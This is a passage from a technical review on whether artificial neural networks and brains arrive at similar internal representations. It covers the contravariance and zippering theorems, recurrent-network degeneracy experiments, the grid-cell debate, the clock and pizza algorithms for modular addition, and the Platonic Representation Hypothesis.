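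The strength of real synapses fluctuates, so brains plausibly face this pressure. Artificial networks may face a similar one when their training favours small weights. But unless the inputs are standardised, the two pressures lead to different groups of solutions, with different representational similarities. Braun and colleagues conclude that robustness to such noise is an inductive bias, not a general principle, so researchers can't assume that systems with the same function have the same representations.

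Their simulations show how this can mislead a comparison. They let networks drift at random through each group of solutions, then used a linear fit to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. The quality of the fit depended more on which group the networks came from than on whether they computed the same function. Networks from the less constrained groups predicted others especially well because they also carried information their own task didn't need. A good linear fit between a network and a brain could therefore partly reflect how much information the network keeps.

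The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted it until its hidden activity for 1,024 of the images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it gave any training image. In a stricter test, they made only changes that preserve the output exactly, such as rescaling units, adding units with no outgoing weights, or splitting a unit into two copies that each send half the signal. All three made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, though splitting did less harm because the copies' errors partly averaged out.

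Ordinary training would not produce an elephant. Braun and colleagues trained the digit network from small initial weights, and before they altered it, its hidden similarities followed the digit classes. The task allows a wide range of hidden similarities, as the elephants show, but training can narrow that range much further.

### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins expect solutions to hard tasks to be similar because there tend to be fewer of them. They call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, so A can't have more solutions than B and usually has fewer. In their example, a network could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background by measuring almost any difference between them. Sorting real photographs into 1,000 categories is harder because the network has to distinguish many kinds of object despite changes in viewpoint and distance.

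Cao and Yamins admit that the principle, stated this way, is a tautology, but they draw practical advice from it. Neuroscientists often study the simplest version of a task. They think this is a mistake when building models, because an easy task has many different solutions, most of which reveal little about the brain. They recommend using realistic, demanding tasks from the start. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* reports experiments in which harder tasks did make the activity of recurrent networks more consistent.

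The tautology supports only half of the principle, because a harder task leaves fewer solutions but not necessarily more similar ones. It could rule out every solution between two very different ones and leave those two as far apart as before. The definition also can't rank most pairs of tasks, such as chess and face recognition, because solving one doesn't solve the other.

With the copying network, the principle has a bigger gap. The task already fixes the output for every input, so no extra demand on the outputs could rule out the stretched and rotated solutions. To conclude that networks solving the same hard task will be similar inside, the principle needs some assumption about the networks themselves. Cao and Yamins hint at one in a footnote suggesting that their approach works best with networks just large enough for the task.

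They also accept that evolutionary history can matter more than the difficulty of the task. Evolution may have found only one of several possible solutions, or kept it because changing it was too hard. There would then be no particular reason to expect a model trained on the same task to resemble the brain.

### The formal version

*Contravariance Theory*, by Yamins and Aran Nayebi, supplies the missing assumptions for layered networks. Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs to get a sum, *z*, and then applies either ReLU or softplus, a smooth version given by log(1 + eᶻ). The theorems compare two networks, A and B, by two standards:

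- *Weak alignment* means that a single linear formula, *z*ᴮ = T*z*ᴬ + *a*, converts a layer's sums in A into the matching sums in B for every input, without losing information.
- *Strong alignment* means that each distinct unit in A has its own counterpart in B. With ReLU, one unit's sum is always the same non-zero multiple of the other's. With softplus, the two sums are equal.

The plain and rotated copying networks are weakly aligned but not strongly aligned.

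A ReLU unit counts as *used* if some inputs push its sum above zero, others push it below, and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty for a layer by *m*, the smallest number of used units in that layer with which a network of the given design can get its error down to a chosen level. If the layer has *d* units in network A, then

share of A's units with an exact counterpart in B ≥ *m*/*d*,

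provided that A and B are weakly aligned at that layer and the next, and that each used unit bends at inputs where the others don't. If the task needs at least 60 of a layer's 100 units, at least 60 of them have counterparts.

Suppose we add ReLUs to the hidden layers of the plain and rotated networks, and let the inputs range from −1 to 1. The plain network's response now bends where *x*₁ = 0 and where *x*₂ = 0, while the rotated network's response bends along the two diagonals. A linear formula can't remove a bend or move it to different inputs. So if a linear formula relates two networks both before and after the ReLUs, their responses must bend at the same inputs. Each used unit in A therefore crosses zero exactly where some unit in B does, which makes one unit's sum a multiple of the other's.

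If the inputs were instead between 0 and 1, the plain network's ReLUs would never switch off, so none of its units would count as used. Only the energy penalty, not the theorem, would then rule out the rotation.

This theorem assumes that the layers already match weakly. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a result they call *zippering*, which assumes a weak match only at the final layer. It requires the earlier layers to be *minimal*, which roughly means that every unit affects the next layer and has a bend that no other unit in its layer shares. Under these conditions, with rare exceptions, the two networks are strongly aligned in all the earlier layers compared. The proof works backwards from the final layer. If the final sums match, so do their bends, and those bends identify the units one layer earlier. The same argument then applies to the layer before that.

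The exceptions are combinations of weights that let different hidden units produce the same result. They take up zero volume in the space of possible weights, as a line has zero area. Yamins and Nayebi credit ChatGPT with several key ideas for the zippering proofs and say they checked the final versions themselves.

Real networks never match perfectly, so there is also an approximate version. The share of a layer's units with a close counterpart is at least

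1 − *e*²(L₁L₂…Lₖ)² / ((1 − θ)² *d*).

Here *e* is the mismatch at the final layer, θ is how closely two units have to match (with 1 meaning exactly), and *d* is the number of units. Each L limits how much a mismatch can grow when traced back through one layer. These factors multiply, so the guarantee can quickly become empty. Suppose every L is 2, θ is 0.9, and we go back ten layers to one with 1,000 units. The formula then guarantees that 90% of the units match only if the final mismatch is below about 0.001. Yamins and Nayebi leave calculating these factors for standard architectures to future work, so it's unclear whether the formula guarantees anything for a network of practical size.

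They extend the results to transformers, in which each part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A transformer can use different coordinates for this total without changing what it computes, so individual coordinates in the stream don't have to match between models. The theory predicts matches inside the parts that write to the stream, which are the attention heads and the ordinary units between them. A researcher who compared only the residual streams of two models could miss these matches.

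### Are brains and large models minimal?

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similar solutions in brains and artificial networks are probably inevitable for hard tasks, if the assumptions hold. They do not measure minimality in brains or networks.

They do argue that large models may be closer to minimal than they look. The ratio *m*/*d* depends on units, and a model can have far more weights than it needs while still using most of the units in each layer. Vision transformers, for example, represent the visual world with layers of only 768 or 3,072 units. Language models also keep improving as developers add capacity, data and computing power, which suggests that the added units are useful.

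That is reasonable evidence that some of the extra units help, but weak evidence that most are necessary. The value of *m* also depends on the chosen error level. A model might need nearly all its units to reach its best score but only a third to do almost as well, and the guarantee would shrink accordingly. Yamins and Nayebi suggest testing directly how many units a model needs by removing units, passing a layer through a bottleneck or retraining narrower models.

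For brains, they speculate that evolution favours minimal circuits because these save energy. Braun and colleagues' experiment gives this some support because superfluous units made their networks more fragile. But a brain has to keep working when neurons die, which is a reason to have spares. The theorems about matching units count identical units once, so they would still apply if the spares were exact copies, but not if the spares responded slightly differently.

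Brain circuits also serve many purposes, as Elber-Dorozko's objection to narrow tasks implies. A neuron that isn't essential for object recognition may be vital for reaching or avoiding collisions. The visual cortex could therefore look far from minimal when measured against object recognition alone, even if the animal needed every cell. A fair test would have to use something closer to everything the circuit does, which is much harder to specify than a set of labelled photographs.

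Another concern is that the theorem's exceptions may not be rare in trained networks. They are rare if weights are spread smoothly over all the possibilities, but training doesn't choose weights that way. Some penalties, for instance, set many weights to exactly zero, which a random draw would almost never do. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions, but they list this as an open question.

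Even if all this holds, zippering starts from two systems whose final layers already match, so it can't explain why a network and an animal would come to compute the same function.

### When energy costs change the algorithm

Stretching or rotating hidden activity changes how a network carries out a computation, but arguably not its algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell also want to know when biological limits affect the algorithm itself. They use a task from Jarvis and colleagues called twisted XOR, in which a network has to give the correct answer for four points:

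| *x* | *y* | *z* | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Δ | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −Δ | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −Δ | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | Δ | 1 |

The network can get the answer by checking whether *x* and *y* have the same sign. It can also get it from the sign of *z* alone, though that signal may be very weak if Δ is small.

A ReLU network can read *z* with two hidden units, one for positive values and one for negative values. If each has an incoming weight of size α and an outgoing weight of size β, a correct answer requires αβΔ = 1. The squared weights sum to 2(α² + β²), and the smallest sum that satisfies this requirement is 4/Δ. The other solution has four hidden units, each responding to just one of the points, and its smallest sum is 8/√(2 + Δ²).

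When Δ is 0.5, the two-unit solution has a weight penalty of 8 and the four-unit solution has one of 5.33. When Δ is 1, the penalties are 4 and 4.62. They are equal when √(2 + Δ²) = 2Δ, or Δ = √(2/3), which is about 0.82. A network under pressure to keep its weights small should memorise the four points when Δ is below that value and read *z* when Δ is above it.

Both networks give the correct output for all four points, but their outputs can differ for other points. Suppose Δ is 0.5 and the new point is (1, 1, −0.5). The two-unit network outputs −1 because *z* is negative. The four-unit network outputs about 0.56 because the new point is most similar to (1, 1, 0.5). Their hidden units also respond differently. Each unit in the four-unit network responds to one familiar point, while each unit in the two-unit network responds to all the points that share an answer. This is why Whittington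 and Dorrell think recordings from single neurons can help identify an algorithm.

Jarvis and colleagues had already found the same threshold without considering energy. They calculated which solution a network learns faster, and the network ends up with that one. So if a network switches algorithms at 0.82, we can't tell from the switch alone whether energy or learning speed caused it. An artificial network with no limit on energy can therefore end up with the same algorithm as one that has to save energy.

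The type of penalty matters too. Suppose the penalty covers squared hidden activity and outgoing weights, but not incoming weights. The network can then amplify a faint *z* without penalty. Summed over the four points, the lowest penalty is about 5.7 for a two-unit solution and 8 for a four-unit solution, whatever the value of Δ. The threshold disappears, and reading *z* always has the lower penalty. Two systems could therefore learn the same task from the same examples and still favor different algorithms because their penalties differ.

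If pressed, Whittington and Dorrell would say that ion channels, spikes, dendrites, glia and oscillations rarely affect which algorithms the brain uses. They expect cortical layers, local circuits and neurotransmitters to affect only how the brain carries out its algorithms. They acknowledge exceptions, such as neurons that compute with the timing of their spikes.

They consider the general design of a network more important than most of these details. In one example, recurrent networks that had to remember arbitrary sequences learned to keep each item in a separate slot, much like the prefrontal cortex. Giving such networks an external memory changed the algorithm they learned, even though the demand was similar. These networks learned to track their position, much like the hippocampus and its neighbouring regions.

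### What the positions can take from these results

Two networks can agree on every input and still have very different hidden activity, which gives the alien-route view some support but doesn't make an alien algorithm likely. Much of the difference is stretching, rotating or duplicating, and pressures that brains and artificial networks may share, such as penalized or unreliable connections, can remove a good part of it. Twisted XOR is more useful to the view's supporters, because its two solutions are different algorithms and the type of penalty can determine which one a network uses. Supporters would still have to find a task that animals perform where brains and networks differ for this reason.

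Supporters of the convergence view now have precise conditions under which two systems would have to match, down to single units. One condition is that the systems produce the same final output, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is about systems with different tasks and different kinds of data. Yamins and Nayebi treat that as a separate idea, supported mostly by empirical evidence so far, and they expect much less guaranteed similarity in that case. Their theorems give no reason to expect that a language model and a visual cortex will share units.

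The function-space view fits the form of the theorems best, since zippering applies only once two systems agree at the final layer. But the view also predicts that partly overlapping functions will produce partly overlapping representations, which none of these theorems proves. The approximate version allows only a small mismatch in outputs, so it doesn't cover two systems that do substantially different things. Braun and colleagues' results also rule out the simplest form of the view, in which a shared function is enough to produce shared representations, because the two systems must also be under similar pressure to save energy or tolerate noise.

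## Experiments that train many small networks on the same task

The theorems describe which solutions a task allows, but not which of them ordinary training finds. Researchers can investigate this by training many small networks on the same task, varying one other thing, such as the random starting weights, the architecture or a penalty on large weights, and comparing the networks' internal solutions. If the solution stays the same, the task probably determines it, at least for networks of that kind. If it changes, the researchers know why, because they varied only one thing. Comparing a network with an animal can't isolate the cause of a difference in this way, because almost everything about the two differs.

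Different starting weights can be enough to change the solution a network learns. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), recurrent networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions to several tasks, even though they all gave the same outputs in training.

### What happens when the task gets harder

The Kempner Institute researchers tested the contravariance principle on 3,400 recurrent networks. At each time step, these networks update their activity by the rule

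*h*ₜ = tanh(W*h*ₜ₋₁ + U*x*ₜ + *b*),

where *h*ₜ is the list of the units' activities, *x*ₜ is the input, W holds the weights between units, U holds the weights from the input, and *b* is a constant for each unit. The function tanh squeezes every result into the range from −1 to 1.

The researchers used four tasks, each with easier and harder versions.

| Task | What the network has to do | How the researchers made it harder |
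|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop memory | Hold the last non-zero signal (1 or −1) on each channel | More channels |
| Delayed discrimination | Compare two pulses separated by a delay and output which was larger | More channels, a longer delay, or a second output for the size of the difference |
| Sine-wave generation | Produce a wave at the frequency given by the input | More channels |
| Path integration | Track position from the direction and speed of each movement | Three dimensions instead of two |

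They trained 50 networks under each condition, each from different starting weights, and stopped training each one soon after its error fell to a level set for that task. The networks they compared therefore performed about equally well.

To compare behaviour, the researchers doubled the length of the trials (or of the delay, in delayed discrimination) and calculated how widely the networks' errors varied. To compare weights, they renumbered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance between the two sets of recurrent weights. To compare *dynamics*, or how activity changes over time, they fitted a linear rule to each network that predicts the next step of activity from the preceding steps. They then rotated one network's rule to fit the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference.

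On every task, harder versions made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike. Behaviour on longer trials also became more consistent. The researchers repeated the experiment with other factors in place of difficulty, with these results:

| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
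| Amount of feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Number of units | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Harder tasks narrowed the range of solutions but still left plenty of variety. As a baseline, the researchers split one network's activity into two samples and measured the distance between them, which was between 0.011 and 0.013 for the easiest flip-flop task. Across the tasks, the distance between two separately trained networks averaged about ten times such baselines.

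The researchers attribute the combination of less similar weights and more similar dynamics to *feature learning*, which is how far training reshapes a network's internal responses. On an easy task, a network can leave its random initial responses mostly unchanged and learn to read the answer from them. A hard task forces it to change those responses, so its weights move further from a starting point that was different for each network. To test this explanation, the researchers increased feature learning directly while keeping the task the same, and again the dynamics converged while the weights spread out.

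However, more feature learning also made behaviour on longer trials less consistent, possibly because the networks had fitted the training conditions too closely. Two networks can therefore grow more alike in how they respond to familiar inputs while diverging on unfamiliar ones. If the same is true of a network and a brain, closely matching activity in one experiment does not guarantee that they will agree in the next.

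The results support the contravariance principle, but for a narrow kind of difficulty. Adding a channel to the flip-flop task means doing the same thing once more, in parallel. This meets Cao and Yamins's definition of a harder task, since any network that can handle three channels can handle one. But it is a much more limited change than going from telling two shapes apart to recognising everything in a photograph.

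The effect of size is harder to explain with Yamins and Nayebi's theorems. They guarantee matching units only in proportion to the share of a layer's units that the task requires, and that share falls as a network gets wider. Yet when the Kempner Institute researchers held the amount of feature learning constant, they found that wider networks were more alike. The results don't conflict, because the theorems are about units in layered networks and the experiment measured dynamics in recurrent ones. But something other than a shortage of spare units must be making the wider networks more alike, most likely a bias in training.

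*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) provides more direct evidence of such a bias. It trained one network normally, then trained others with a penalty whenever a linear formula could predict their activity from that of the earlier networks. Networks usually remember information by settling into a steady pattern of activity. The penalised networks instead held it in constantly changing patterns, and sometimes did better on difficult tests that differed from their training. The tasks therefore allowed solutions that ordinary training hadn't found.

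When a hundred networks trained by the same method agree, their agreement is partly due to the method, which weakens one argument for the convergence view. Brains probably learn by a different rule, so they could have settled on solutions that gradient training rarely reaches.

### The dispute over grid cells

The recurrent networks above had no counterpart in the brain to compare them with. Grid cells do allow a comparison, because neuroscientists know what these neurons do and can check whether training reproduces it. The places where a grid cell fires form a hexagonal pattern across the floor, and neighbouring cells form modules within which the patterns have the same spacing and orientation. A common theory is that grid cells help with path integration, the fourth task in the Kempner experiments.

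*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) recounts that Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks on path integration and found units with grid-like activity, though the grids were often square. Later networks produced hexagonal ones. These results seemed to explain why animals have grid cells. If any network that learns to track its position develops them, animals presumably have them for the same reason.

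Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, challenged this after examining more than 11,000 networks. Almost all of the networks learned path integration, but almost none developed grid-like units unless the researchers chose the training target to produce them. Many of these networks have to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds around one location, rather than output their position as a pair of coordinates. Researchers must choose the shape of that response, which could be a simple bump or a bump surrounded by a ring where activity dips below normal. Networks trained on the second shape have produced hexagonal grids. Both shapes encode position, so the choice seems to have little to do with navigation.

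Schaeffer and colleagues add that the units they did obtain lacked key properties of real grid cells, and that the targets may not be biologically plausible. They conclude that deep learning provides no "free lunch" for neuroscience, because a model won't resemble the brain unless researchers build in substantial inductive bias.

Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues, whose theory of grid cells was one of those criticized, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that hexagonal grids emerge reliably where their theory predicts them and don't emerge where it predicts none. On this account, most of the 11,000 networks failed because they didn't meet the theory's conditions for grids. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) then questioned the theory's assumptions in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* and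 suggested that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

Both sides accept that path integration alone is not enough. They disagree about whether we can learn something about the brain from the extra conditions, or whether those were simply the ones that gave the desired result. To settle this, researchers need to find out whether the brain meets the conditions, for instance whether real place cells pass on a signal with the required dip around the bump, and they can't learn that by training more networks.

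The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* judges the trained networks more favorably than Schaeffer and colleagues do. It says that networks that only have to encode position efficiently develop hexagonal grids that point in different directions, and that adding path integration aligns these grids into a module. The two demands together may therefore explain more than either does alone. But no one has yet reported finding in a trained network the mechanism used by the leading hand-built models, in which *conjunctive* grid cells respond to both place and direction of movement and shift the network's activity accordingly. A trained network could therefore have realistic grid cells and still update its position by another method.

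Trained networks have matched biology more closely on a simpler variable, the direction an animal is facing. In the fly's brain, a ring of neurons holds a single bump of activity whose position gives the heading. Nearby neurons excite each other and inhibit those further away, which keeps the bump together, and signals about turning move it around the ring. Neuroscientists call this an attractor circuit, because activity that strays from the bump returns to it. Whittington and Dorrell cite findings that networks trained to path-integrate learn the same kind of circuit. They also claim a match with the mammalian grid-cell system, but this is hard to reconcile with the missing conjunctive cells.

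A plausible reason for the difference is that heading is a single angle, so a ring is the obvious way to represent it, whereas position on a floor can be represented with coordinates, bumps or grids. The fly's circuit also does roughly the one job the network was trained for, while researchers still dispute what grid cells are for. The function-space view would predict this pattern, but there are only two cases.

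### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers know exactly what function modular addition is, which they can't say of the function of grid cells. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. There are few enough possible inputs that researchers can test them all, confirm that two networks give the same answers, and then ask whether they get them in the same way.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network places every number on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 6 becomes 180°. The network doesn't store the angles themselves, only the positions of the two points:

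- 8 becomes (cos 240°, sin 240°) = (−0.5, −0.87)
- 6 becomes (cos 180°, sin 180°) = (−1, 0)

It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5
- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Finally, the network scores every possible answer by how close it lies to this point, and outputs the one with the highest score. The method is often called a Fourier algorithm because each coordinate rises and falls as a wave when the number increases, and Fourier analysis is the mathematics of breaking things down into waves. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises the finding that, during training, the network first memorised the examples, then formed this circuit, and then cleared out what was left of the memorised answers.

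In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this the clock algorithm and found a second one. They trained single-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some had normal attention, which weighs how strongly tokens relate to each other, and others had attention fixed at a constant value. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles, and both could get every answer right. The networks with fixed attention computed the point halfway between the two numbers, which falls inside the circle, and used its direction to find the answer instead of adding the angles.

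To see why this works, consider some pairs that add up to 2 on the 12-hour clock.

| Pair | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | 30° | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 0° and 60° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 8 + 6 | 240° and 180° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 3 + 11 | 90° and 330° | 30° | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 120° and 300° | None | 0 |

The directions 30° and 210° are opposite ends of one line through the centre. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 lies on that line, and each other total has its own line. The network can therefore find the total by identifying which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines are shaped like slices of pizza, which gives the algorithm its name.

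The last row shows where the method fails. When two numbers lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint for 1 + 7 is also the centre, but the answer is different, so the midpoint isn't enough to determine the answer. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a clock network with three still got every answer right.

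The two algorithms also leave different traces in the scores. If θ is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle, the score for a possible answer *c* is

- clock: cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(θ(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

For 8 + 6, the correct answer scores 1 with the clock and 0.87 with the pizza. The pizza score is lower because it is multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers get farther apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the networks with fixed attention. For single circles taken from one of these networks, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

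The clock algorithm has to multiply two activities, which attention makes easy. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which a pair of ReLUs can compute, as in the network that drops the minus sign. To test whether this difference explains which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed normal and fixed attention in varying proportions. As the share of normal attention rose, the networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at a higher share, presumably because their ReLU layers could do more of the computation.

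This result is a better argument for the alien-route view than anything in Karpathy's list of differences. The function, data and training method stayed the same, and one feature of the architecture determined which algorithm the networks learned. Attention also relies on a kind of multiplication that would be awkward for neurons. Applying the result to brains is still a guess, because nobody has shown that any animal does a comparable calculation in either way.

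Most of the transformers arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, not on the clean circles that clocks and pizzas use. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks to others. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

But the clock and the pizza may be less different than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. One group in a pizza network responded to every fourth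 number or so. The answer is the only candidate shared by several groups with different spacings.

These networks use the same algorithm if "algorithm" means the overall plan of combining several partial answers, but not if it includes how each partial answer comes about. An engineer who wants to know how a network will break needs the second description, because it predicts which sums will fail when a researcher removes a circle. The first may be enough for someone who wants to know what to look for in an unfamiliar network. Much of the disagreement between the alien-route and convergence views could come from this choice of description, and evidence alone won't settle which one to use.

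### One picture, two histories

In the modular addition experiments, the differences came from the architecture. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) kept the architecture fixed and varied how the network was found.

The examples come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture is drawn by a small network that receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents. The program then created the next generation by altering the parent networks' weights and occasionally adding units. Nobody set a goal in advance, but one line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

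Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in regular layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull image. The two pictures look identical. Each picture shows its network's output at every pixel, so the two networks compute practically the same function.

Each hidden unit also responds to every pixel, so its activity can be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures become symmetrical in the early layers and stay that way. Separate units represent features such as the eyes and mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the pictures are patchworks of irregular shapes, and the two halves of the skull don't match until the output layer.

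Changing any one of several weights in the bred network opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink, whereas changing a single weight in the trained network smears or distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network draws the left and right sides separately when it could have used one set of instructions for both, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

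Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network, like the rotated copying network, would look just as orderly in combinations of units instead of single units. They looked at the main combinations and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network was still disordered, while the bred one varied sensibly. They found the same contrast for two other pictures, and the disorder also appeared in networks built from ReLUs.

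They think the order of learning is the main cause. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later generations inherited the symmetry. Gradient training fitted the pixels directly, without any pressure to learn symmetry first. Selection and mutation don't seem to be enough by themselves, because in earlier work, networks that evolved towards a fixed target picture were more bloated than the originals. But the human visitors' choices may also explain the difference. People like symmetrical pictures, and a network whose small changes gave pleasing results would have had more descendants. In that case, the orderly structure reflects thousands of human choices about what a good variation looks like, information that the trained network never received.

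Either way, the experiment supports the weak premise in the argument from origins, that different histories can lead to different insides. It also adds to the idea of a function space, because the two skull networks compute the same function now, but small changes lead them to very different functions. They therefore differ in what they are likely to learn next, which a test of current behaviour would not reveal.

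It's unclear how far this applies to large models. Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are fractured too. Their example is GPT-3, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but they can't tell whether it had learned one general procedure or just covered more cases. They also suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn the symmetry, because drawing each half separately would become wasteful. Training on a single picture is about the easiest kind of task and doesn't create that pressure.

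### From small networks to brains and large models

Modular addition refutes the idea that one function always leads to one algorithm, since a single counterexample is enough. But like most of these experiments, it doesn't show how often large systems differ. Small tasks are easy, and the contravariance principle predicts variety on easy tasks. A supporter of the convergence view can therefore accept every result about clocks, pizzas and skulls and still expect capable systems to agree.

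If only hard tasks count, though, supporters need evidence from hard tasks, and the trend in the Kempner experiments is weak evidence about them. It covers tasks with one channel to a few, in networks with up to 512 units, and may not continue to systems that see or talk. Large models and brains also use the same units for many tasks at once, which could force them towards shared solutions or give them more ways to differ.

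Small networks are more useful for finding causes. Zhong and colleagues could vary attention smoothly and watch the algorithm switch, which would be enormously expensive with a large language model and impossible with a brain. Such experiments suggest checking whether larger systems can multiply activities, what they learned first, and how strongly their training favours small or sparse weights.

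Small networks also make experiments easy to repeat. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms developed several internal structures for the same task, but the units behind the slowest rhythm stayed largely independent of the others across training runs. Someone who had studied only one network couldn't have known which of its features were accidental. Researchers who study the internals of a large model usually have only one trained version of it, so they face this problem whether or not they compare the model with a brain.

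Researchers can compare many animals of the same species. The Kempner Institute researchers suggest training animals on a second task alongside the first, as they did with their networks, which had to output the size of a difference as well as its direction. If the animals' behaviour also became more alike, that would be some evidence that harder tasks narrow the range of solutions in brains as they do in small networks.

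## Whether artificial networks come to represent the world alike

Retraining a large model fifty times to see which of its features recur is too expensive, but developers have already trained hundreds of models in different ways. Researchers can give two of these models the same inputs and measure how similar their activity is. Models with similar representations can still use different algorithms. The clock and pizza networks, for example, both placed numbers on circles but then added them differently.

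### How to compare two representations

Two networks may have different numbers of units, and a unit in one may have no counterpart in the other. So researchers usually work out which inputs each network represents similarly, then compare those similarities between the networks.

In a hypothetical example, an image network with one unit receives photographs of five things, and a text network with one unit receives their names. The image unit responds more the less a thing resembles a ball, and the text unit responds more the more a thing has to do with sport.

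| Item | Image unit | Text unit | Nearest item for the image network | Nearest item for the text network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lime | 1 | 0 | Tennis ball | Lemon |
| Lemon | 3 | 1 | Lime | Lime |
| Banana | 7 | 4 | Lemon | Lemon |
| Tennis ball | 0 | 9 | Lime | Racket |
| Racket | 12 | 11 | Banana | Tennis ball |

*Mutual nearest neighbours* measures how many of an item's *k* closest neighbours the two networks share:

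score = average over items of (number of shared neighbours / *k*).

With *k* = 1, the lemon and the banana each have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. With *k* = 2, the score is also 0.4. But two unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, where *n* is the number of items. That is 0.25 for *k* = 1 and 0.5 for *k* = 2, so a score of 0.4 is above chance with one neighbour and below chance with two.

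*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses every pair of items:

RSA = rank correlation between the distances *d*ᴬ(*i*, *j*) and *d*ᴮ(*i*, *j*).

The tennis ball and racket are the most distant of the ten pairs in the image network but the second closest in the text network. Disagreements like this reduce the correlation to 0.14.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also uses every pair, but it takes the size of each similarity into account as well as the order. After subtracting each unit's average activity, it multiplies two items' activities unit by unit and adds up the results. If K*ᵢⱼ* is this sum for items *i* and *j* in one network and L*ᵢⱼ* is the sum in the other, then

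CKA = ΣK*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ* / √(ΣK*ᵢⱼ*² × ΣL*ᵢⱼ*²).

The example scores 0.25. Rotating a network's activity doesn't change its CKA, so the plain and rotated copying networks from earlier would score 1. The plain and stretched ones would score about 0.71 if their two inputs vary independently and by the same amount.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and two colleagues at MIT, relies mainly on comparing nearest neighbours. The researchers had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one the paper makes.

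Huh and colleagues argue that networks should converge on a single representation of the world, whatever their data or training objective. Their reasoning is that photographs and sentences are different records of one world, so a network that models either well enough must capture the statistics of that world. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

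Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by how many of a set of visual tasks each could do well. The more capable models agreed more with each other about which photographs were alike. The researchers then compared vision models, which received Wikipedia images, with language models, which received the captions. The score measured how closely an image's ten nearest neighbours matched its caption's. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models better, but the highest score was 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and perfect agreement is 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

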